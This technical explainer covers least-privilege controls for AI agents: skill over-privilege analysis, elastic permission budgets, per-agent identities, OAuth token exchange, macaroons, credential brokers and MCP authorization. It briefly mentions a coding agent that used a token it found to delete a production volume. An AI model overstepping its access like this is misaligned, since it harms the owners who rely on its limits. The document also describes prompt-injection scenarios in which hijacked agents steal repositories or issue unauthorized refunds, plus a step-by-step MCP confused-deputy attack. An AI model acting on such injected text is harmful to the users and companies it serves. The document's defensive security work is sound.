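SkillScope maps a skill's instructions and code as a graph of actions, generates tasks a user might plausibly request, and replays each task with a suspicious action removed. The action counts as over-privileged if the request didn't authorize it or the task still succeeds without it. Wu and colleagues confirmed at least one over-privileged action in 6,590 of 68,312 working skills from public marketplaces, or just under 10%.

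SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only for tasks that need it. This cut over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task in the test still succeeded. However, if the action comes from the skill's written instructions, the new condition is presumably also text that the model has to follow, so checking the resulting tool call would still be useful.

### The objection that fixed limits break flexible agents

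A general-purpose assistant is harder to limit than the refunds agent, which does only one kind of job. Parkinson and colleagues' *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a broad personal token. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarize one repository's open issues, it needs only two reading tools and access to that repository. A token with only that access would have blocked the kind of injection that Milanta and Beurer-Kellner demonstrated. But the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository.

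Asking the user for permission each time is a weak solution. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably legitimate, but a person who approves almost every request will be slow to notice one that should be refused.

Their reply is to let permissions stretch and then spring back. The agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more within an outer boundary that its owner has set. Each loan expires, after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in their example, and it draws on a budget that refills over time. While the loan lasts, the cost per minute is:

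cost = s × Σ hᵢwᵢ

- wᵢ is the power of permission i: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
- hᵢ starts at 1 and rises when the agent has recently made many requests.
- s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination.

The system forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that sends data out or changes something, a combination close to Willison's lethal trifecta. The value of s is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The system refuses the third however much budget remains. It also records what the session has already accessed, so an agent can't read private code, give up that permission and then post in public.

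The agent sees these costs and can return permissions early. In the worked example, an assistant fixing a build borrows permission to read the code, asks for write access six minutes later and returns both six minutes after that. This costs 93 units, while borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 240.

The budget also limits a hijacked agent. In the example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at five a minute, so the agent can use at most 900 in an hour. That is enough to hold 15 reading permissions for the full hour at the lowest rate, and fewer once the multipliers apply.

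### Whether elastic least privilege works

Nobody has tested the full proposal. The worked example comes from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the behavior visible, and they warn against reading it as an empirical result. They leave building and verifying the system that issues the permissions to future work.

The proposal suggests comparing agents that see no costs, agents that get an instruction, agents that see costs, and agents that see costs and have an enforced budget. Parkinson and colleagues later covered the first three in their experiment with labelled tools in ToolPrivBench. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. The labels were fixed numbers, whereas the proposal calls for costs that change with what the agent already holds. The budget, the expiring loans and the memory of past access remain untested.

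The budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but a theft may take only seconds. In the simulated attack, an injected agent gained access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out. The ban on certain permission combinations, not the budget, stopped it from publishing them. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend banning irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. Their guarantees also assume that every credential passes through the system that issues permissions. PocketOS's coding agent found its token in an unrelated file, so such a system would not have counted it.

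Forbidding the combination would also block routine replies at the invented company. Its mail reader takes in untrusted text, its records agent reads customer data, and its orchestrator sends mail. Under the proposal, worker agents share their parent's session history, so answering a customer's question about an order would combine all three properties and the system would refuse. The company would need an exception for each reply, or a trusted step that passes only cleaned data to a new session. The fixed-value replies that Jacob and colleagues tested could be part of that step.

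### Harmful calls that the rules allow

An attacker who knows the refund rule can commit fraud without breaking it. Someone with 50 customer accounts could place an order on each and use false complaints to persuade the refunds agent to return $100 every time. Each refund is under the limit and goes to the right customer, and the policy engine cannot detect that the complaints are false. A company-wide daily limit on total refunds would cap the loss, though it would also delay legitimate refunds on a busy day.

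The research systems have similar gaps. Progent's scope excludes attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that leads an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices. Shi and colleagues left two hotel-booking attacks of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests. Progent also doesn't address false statements in an agent's written answer. Iyer and Babu's gating doesn't stop an agent from passing bad arguments to a tool that the system has already revealed.

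Rules that apply to single tool calls can also allow dangerous sequences of calls. A few developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* controlled which tools could be combined, to keep sensitive data out of services that shouldn't receive it.

### Policies that are too broad

A policy model may allow more than the task needs even without an attacker. For example, if a user asks an agent to "sort out the refund for this customer", the policy model might allow a refund of any amount because the request doesn't specify one. Progent would enforce that rule exactly as written. Its solver can't detect that a first policy is too broad, because it compares each new policy with the previous one.

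Progent lets an operator set fixed rules that take priority over any generated policy. A company could forbid all refunds over $100, for example, and let the model narrow the permission further for each ticket. This suits the refunds agent because the company knows the maximum in advance. Setting a fixed limit for a general-purpose assistant is harder, because a $5,000 payment could be a mistake or the user's rent.

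When a policy is broad, the agent's choice of tool still matters. Progent's standard refusal message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue the task. That helps when the blocked call was a mistake. But models in ToolPrivBench often turned to more powerful tools after a failure, and a refusal may have the same effect if the policy allows such a tool. Under elastic least privilege, the refusal would instead give its reason and suggest a less privileged alternative, if one exists.

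### Refusals that lead staff to widen permissions

Tight rules sometimes block legitimate work. For example, a customer returns a $140 coat, and the refunds agent can't refund it because the amount is over its limit. If this happens several times a day, somebody will probably raise the limit to $1,000, and may also drop the check on the order's owner if that has caused refusals. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that an error in a detailed policy can break a working function or open a security hole.

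If refused refunds go to a person who can approve them individually, staff can handle exceptions without raising the agent's $100 limit. They can also review the approved exceptions to see whether the limit is too low. Ten approved refunds between $100 and $150 might justify raising it to $150, but not to $1,000.

Elastic least privilege includes a similar procedure. When an agent has borrowed the same permission in many recent tasks, the system proposes adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides. The system also proposes removing permissions that the agent no longer uses. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the system use its own records to write the explanation shown to the owner, because a prompt-injected agent would describe its request as routine. They also warn that additions that each look reasonable can together give the agent far too much access.

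## Limiting each agent's credentials and what it can delegate

A $100 limit on the refunds agent's tool calls does not restrict someone who copies the agent's credential and connects to the refund service directly. Only the credential's own limits and the service's checks restrict that person, or any other agent that receives the credential in a handoff.

### A separate identity for each agent

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends a dedicated identity for every agent instead of a shared secret or a reused service account. Each identity has a documented purpose and a named owner, who approves changes and responds when something goes wrong.

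Suppose the invented customer-service company finds a $60 refund that nobody can explain. The refund service's log might contain either of these entries:

| Field | All five agents share an account | Each agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `support-agents` | `refunds-agent` |
| Role | `support-all` | `refunds-under-100` |
| On behalf of | Blank | The support manager |
| Request number | Blank | 8841 |
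| Action | Refund of $60 on order 7001 | Refund of $60 on order 7001 |

The difference in the first two rows comes from giving agents separate identities. The user and the request number appear only if the agents pass them with each call. Microsoft recommends recording both so an investigator can follow one request from the orchestrator through the tool call to the system behind it.

If the refunds agent is compromised, the company can disable its identity while the other four agents keep working. Customers wait longer for refunds, but another agent still reads their mail. Microsoft advises companies to rehearse this kind of shutdown, including replacing credentials and undoing an agent's actions. The company also has to cancel tokens the agent already holds, because blocking new logins leaves those tokens working.

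Surapani and colleagues recommend four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. If a company deletes an identity instead of retiring it, investigators may find log entries under a name they can no longer look up. Surapani and colleagues also warn of "shadow agents", which employees set up without registering them, often using their own accounts or a shared key. These agents have no inventory entry or owner. Slow registration encourages people to create them, so the approved route has to be the easier one.

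A separate identity can still have far too many permissions, as the roles from AWS's starter toolkit did. Having separate identities also does little to isolate the agents if all five can read the file containing all their secrets. One remedy is to have the hosting platform verify each running program's identity, and to let the program use that identity only to request narrower credentials.

### Temporary elevation

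Under Microsoft's guidance, an agent keeps one identity with a minimal role and receives additional permissions only while a particular job needs them. Microsoft does not recommend creating a new identity for every task.

Temporary access suits cases like the $140 coat, which exceeded the refunds agent's $100 limit. Once an employee approves the refund, the agent may refund up to $140 on that order for ten minutes. Its limit then returns to $100 automatically. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

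Microsoft's guidance also describes how an agent's standing role tends to grow. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it a broader role than the fixes require. Microsoft recommends separate roles for gathering evidence and making changes, with further approval for actions such as deleting or exporting data.

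### Short-lived tokens for one service

An issuer can limit a token's lifetime and its audience, which is the service meant to accept it. Suppose the refunds agent's token lasts five minutes and its audience is the refund service. A thief who finds the token in yesterday's log can't use it because it has expired. Even before it expires, the thief can't use it at the ticket system if that system checks the audience.

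Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who has them. A proof-of-possession token also requires a private key that stays with the agent, so a thief can't use the token alone. But Surapani and colleagues point out that the key doesn't prove that the agent's model had a legitimate reason to make the call.

Short token lifetimes help much less when the attacker controls the agent itself, because the agent can keep requesting new tokens until the company disables its identity. Even then, the last token may still work until it expires, since services can often verify a signed token without contacting the issuer. A five-minute lifetime limits that remaining access to five minutes.

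A token can also outlast its task. If the manager closes the refund ticket after one minute, the agent still has four minutes of authority it no longer needs. Surapani and colleagues suggest considering the state of the task and the number of earlier uses. For example, the refund service could refuse a refund once the ticket is closed.

### The subset rule

Microsoft observes that teams often can't explain whether an agent acts under its own identity, under authority delegated by a user, or under some mix of the two. The safe rule for delegation is that the authority at each handoff must be a subset of the authority before it:

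A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

Here A₀ is what the user can do, A₁ is what the first agent receives, and so on. The sets may be equal, but a later one must never contain anything that an earlier one lacks. The agent that finally acts has the effective permission

E = U ∩ G ∩ T

where U is what the user may do, G is what the agent may do, and T is what the task requires.

Suppose a support manager opens ticket 512 and presses a button to refund customer 88 the $60 paid for order 7001. Ordinary software, not a model, takes the order number and amount from the order database and writes the task's limits.

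| Source of the limit | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Support manager | Read and update any ticket, change customer records, refund up to $500 on any order |
| Refunds agent | Refund up to $100 on any order |
| Task | Read and update ticket 512, refund up to $60 on order 7001 |
| All three together | Refund up to $60 on order 7001 |

The refunds agent can't use the manager's right to refund $500 or to change customer records. If an employee with no right to issue refunds starts the same task, the intersection is empty and the agent can do nothing.

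Under the subset rule, the orchestrator can't pass on authority it doesn't have, so it needs authority for refunds even though the company doesn't want it to issue them itself. The solution is to give it a token that covers the refund but that only the authorization server (the service that issues the company's tokens) accepts. The orchestrator can exchange this token for another one, but can't use it to issue the refund.

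### Token exchange step by step

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program trades one token for another. The document is an internet standard, also known as RFC 8693. A request contains a subject token, which identifies the person or program on whose behalf the work is done. It can also contain an actor token, which identifies whoever will do the work. For the refund, the exchange could go like this:

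1. The manager signs in and presses the button. The authorization server issues a task token that identifies her and contains the limits of the task.
2. The orchestrator presents the task token as the subject token and its own identity token as the actor token. It asks for a token addressed to the refunds agent that covers only the refund.
3. The authorization server verifies both tokens, applies the company's policy and returns a new token. This one records the manager as the user and the orchestrator as the actor.
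4. The orchestrator sends the task and the new token to the refunds agent.
5. The refunds agent presents that token as the subject token and its own identity token as the actor token. It asks for a token addressed to the refund service.
6. The authorization server returns a token that lasts one minute. The manager is still the user, the refunds agent is now the current actor, and the orchestrator appears as an earlier actor.
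7. The refund service checks the token and issues the refund.

| | Task token | Token for the refunds agent | Token for the refund service |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Support manager | Support manager | Support manager |
| Current actor | None | Orchestrator | Refunds agent |
| Earlier actor | None | None | Orchestrator |
| Audience | Authorization server | Refunds agent | Refund service |
| Permission | Read and update ticket 512, refund up to $60 on order 7001 | Refund up to $60 on order 7001 | Refund up to $60 on order 7001 |
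| Lifetime | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

Because the permission row includes an order number and an amount, it would need something like Rich Authorization Requests. The orchestrator would make a separate exchange to read or update the ticket.

Whether the log can show the agent's involvement depends on the actor token. With only a subject token, the new token identifies just the manager, so the refund service can't distinguish the agent from her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the new token identifies both the agent and the manager.

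In the standard's signed token format, the actors are nested, with the earliest innermost. The receiving service must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, and earlier actors are included only for information. The refund service therefore can't use the earlier actors to narrow the permission, so the authorization server has to apply every limit before it issues the token.

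A token can also include a `may_act` field that identifies the party allowed to act for the user. If this field in the step 3 token identifies the refunds agent, the authorization server can reject an exchange request from a different agent.

### What the standard does not enforce

Token exchange allows a new token to carry narrower permissions but does not require it. The request's scope field is optional, and Jones and colleagues leave the rules about trust and permissions to each deployment. An authorization server could answer step 5 with the manager's full right to refund $500 and still comply with the standard, so the company has to configure the subset rule itself.

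An agent can also request too much access by accident. If it names two scopes and two services in one request, it is requesting both scopes at both services. An agent that needs only to read tickets and write refunds would therefore also request permission to write tickets and read refunds. Making a separate request for each service avoids this.

The server should also verify which program is making the request. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for other tokens.

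The exchange normally leaves the old token valid and creates no lasting link between it and the new one. If the company revokes the manager's task token, the tokens derived from it may keep working unless the company's own software cancels them too. This is another reason for the one-minute lifetime in step 6.

The record of who delegated to whom is also less uniform than the example suggests. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard allows a list of earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating it over several exchanges. They propose six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the chain each party can see. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the lack of a consistent way, across different kinds of OAuth token, to record that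 an agent is acting for a user or to indicate what kind of actor it is. Both documents are drafts and may change or lapse.

### Checks at the receiving service

Microsoft's guidance requires the tools and services at the end of the chain to check the token's claims, roles and scope on every call, instead of relying on the orchestrator to do it. If a service assumes that an earlier component checked the request, an attacker who controls the orchestrator can use that service freely.

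Suppose text in ticket 512 leads the orchestrator to request $400 for order 9314. In step 2, the authorization server refuses because the task token doesn't cover that order. The orchestrator could instead send the refunds agent a plain message asking for the refund. The agent might try to comply, but its token still covers only $60 on order 7001, and the refund service would reject anything else.

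Requiring every agent to have a token from the current task also reduces the blast radius. With standing credentials, an attacker who steered the orchestrator could use seven permissions in the fully scoped design. With task tokens, the attacker could use only three (`tickets:read`, `tickets:write` and `refunds:create`), and only on one ticket and one order. A confirmation email would add `mail:send`, so the token should also restrict email to a fixed recipient address. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator's program, not just its model, could collect the task tokens for every job in progress.

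Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put such checks. A check close to the model can use more information about the task, but an attacker may find a way around it. A check at the service is harder to bypass, but the service can often identify only the credential used for the call. A token that identifies the user and the agent and lists the limits of the task gives the service some of the missing information.

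### Narrowing a token without its issuer

Every exchange requires a request to the authorization server, which adds delay and fails when the server is down. Kolhe notes that the holder of a conventional OAuth token can't restrict it without going back to the issuer. Some other kinds of token let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced one such credential. They started from browser cookies, which are simple to use but, according to their slides, easy to steal and broad in authority. A macaroon is a similar token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats.

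The design uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a code that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer has a secret key K and gives the token an identifier. Each new caveat c then produces a new code, or signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

Suppose the orchestrator receives a macaroon for refunds, with the caveat "order 7001" as c₁ and the signature s₁. It adds "no more than $60" as c₂, computes s₂, and sends the refunds agent the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₁. The refunds agent can add a third caveat in the same way. It can't remove the $60 limit, because that requires s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂.

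The refund service has K, so it can recompute the signatures from the beginning. It compares the last one with the token's signature, then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for such schemes and analyzes several constructions, including one based on certificates.

An agent can't widen a narrowed macaroon, but the orchestrator doesn't have to narrow its macaroon before passing it on. If the orchestrator forwards its own copy unchanged, the refunds agent gets every permission that copy carries. The service must also be able to evaluate each caveat. Macaroons are bearer credentials too, so anyone who steals one can use it for whatever its caveats allow.

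Kolhe describes chains of this kind as proof of who restricted what. A plain macaroon doesn't prove who added a restriction, because anyone who holds the token can add a caveat and the signature doesn't identify them. The issuer also never sees the handoff, so it can't refuse or record it as an authorization server would.

Madden (2024) shows how to combine macaroons with OAuth by writing the usual scope, audience and expiry fields as caveats. If several expiry times apply, the earliest one counts. His main objection to macaroons is that they have no standard. Kolhe, who works for the identity provider Okta, wrote in March 2026 that no major identity provider natively supported macaroons or the similar Biscuits format.

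Current proposals adapt the idea to agents. Surapani and colleagues describe the Agent Identity Protocol, whose "Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens" combine an agent's identity, its narrowed authority and evidence of where that authority came from. The tokens form a chain across calls made through MCP and Agent2Agent. The review regards these as early proposals, which depend on tool servers adopting them and on a shared vocabulary for describing the limits.

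### Credential brokers

A credential broker keeps a secret away from the agent altogether. It works in four steps:

1. The agent sends the broker a request with no key in it.
2. The broker verifies the agent's identity and checks whether that agent may make the request.
3. The broker adds the key and forwards the request to the service.
4. The broker returns the service's response to the agent.

A prompt injection can't make the agent reveal a key it never had. The LiteLLM gateway from the earlier example is this kind of broker for model providers' keys. A vault that gives the key to the agent offers less protection, because anyone who controls the agent can copy the key.

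In a response to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Project Navi LLC proposed a broker for software development agents. The design puts an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in separate containers. It also includes "capability leases" and a procedure for asking a person for consent.

Brokers are especially useful with services that offer only broad keys. If a hosting company's token can both edit web domains and delete databases, a broker can forward the first kind of request and refuse the second. If PocketOS's token had existed only inside such a broker, the coding agent could not have used it to delete the production volume.

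This works only if the broker restricts each key to preset destinations. If the agent can choose the destination, an attacker can get the broker to send the key to the attacker's server. The broker also has to remove any secrets from a service's responses.

A broker can become a confused deputy without ever losing its keys. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on MCP servers that connect many programs to an outside service under one shared client identity:

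1. A user approves the connection, and the outside service stores a cookie in her browser so that it needn't ask again.
2. The attacker registers a program with the MCP server and sends the user a link.
3. When she opens the link, the outside service recognizes the cookie and skips the approval page.
4. The MCP server sends a login code to the attacker's address. The attacker trades the code for a token and can then use the server as if they were the user.

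The outside service treats every program behind the MCP server as one client, so a user who approves one program approves them all. MCP's guidance requires the server to ask the user to approve each program separately before it contacts the outside service.

### Rules in the Model Context Protocol

*Authorization* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification dated July 28, 2026, makes authorization optional. Servers that agents reach over the web should follow its OAuth rules if they support authorization. Servers that communicate with the agent through a local process should instead take credentials from their environment, so the OAuth rules don't protect keys in a developer's environment variables.

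The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for that server, and forbids it from passing an agent's token on to another service. To call another service, the server must use a separate token from that service's authorization server. The document recommends short-lived access tokens but does not require them.

Without this rule, a thief could take a token from one service and use it at another that accepted it. The last service might also attribute a request to the wrong party in its logs.

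But the rule does not limit the permissions of the server's own credential. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) points out that the specification does not cover how a server authenticates to the services behind it. The MCP server in the invoice example could therefore follow the rule and still connect with an account that can read the payroll table. Token exchange would let the server obtain a credential limited to the manager's rights, if the database accepted it.

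The specification is less strict about scopes. Programs should request only the scopes they need, and servers should indicate which scopes a request requires. If a server doesn't indicate this at first, the program requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the protocol's security guidance names publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. If a server makes this mistake, programs that follow the specification will request every possible scope.

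When an agent later needs another scope, the server rejects the call and identifies the missing scope. The program should then request a new token that covers both its earlier scopes and the new one. The Agentic AI Foundation says this supports long-running work because an agent keeps the permissions it still needs. However, an agent that wrote one file in the morning may still have write access in the afternoon. Microsoft advises returning to the minimal role when the job is done, which an operator has to arrange separately.

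### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published in February for a project at NIST's cybersecurity center. It consists mostly of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation from a user, and whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. Microsoft's guidance takes a position on the last question, but NIST has left it open.

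The project is considering existing standards instead of designing new ones. The candidates include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. Booth and colleagues plan to build examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The first phase covers agents inside companies but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not address the malicious research assistant in Unit 42's stock-purchase demonstration.

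NIST accepted comments until April 2 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors, is due to speak on November 10, 2026, about the next steps.

### Harm within a valid credential

Limits on credentials, like limits on tool arguments, can't detect a false complaint. If a customer lies about a broken lamp and the manager believes it, every check in the refund example passes. A broker likewise adds the key to any request that its rules allow, regardless of why the agent made it.

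A hijacked agent can also reuse its token until the token expires. One minute is enough for hundreds of automated requests, so the refund service still needs its limit on total refunds per order. For irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, the company may prefer a token that works only once.

Many services don't support any of this. Few of the Security Copilot plugins that Winterford and colleagues examined supported OAuth, for example. If a service offers only one key with every permission, an authorization server can't narrow those permissions. A broker can restrict what agents do with the key, but anyone who gets hold of the key still has every permission.

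The company also has to protect whatever issues the tokens. An attacker who steals the authorization server's signing key can create tokens for any user and any agent, and services that rely on that signature will accept them. With macaroons, an attacker who steals the key K can do the same for every service that shares it, so each service should have its own key. Making tokens short-lived doesn't solve this, because the attacker can keep creating new ones. A compromised broker or vault exposes every key it stores.
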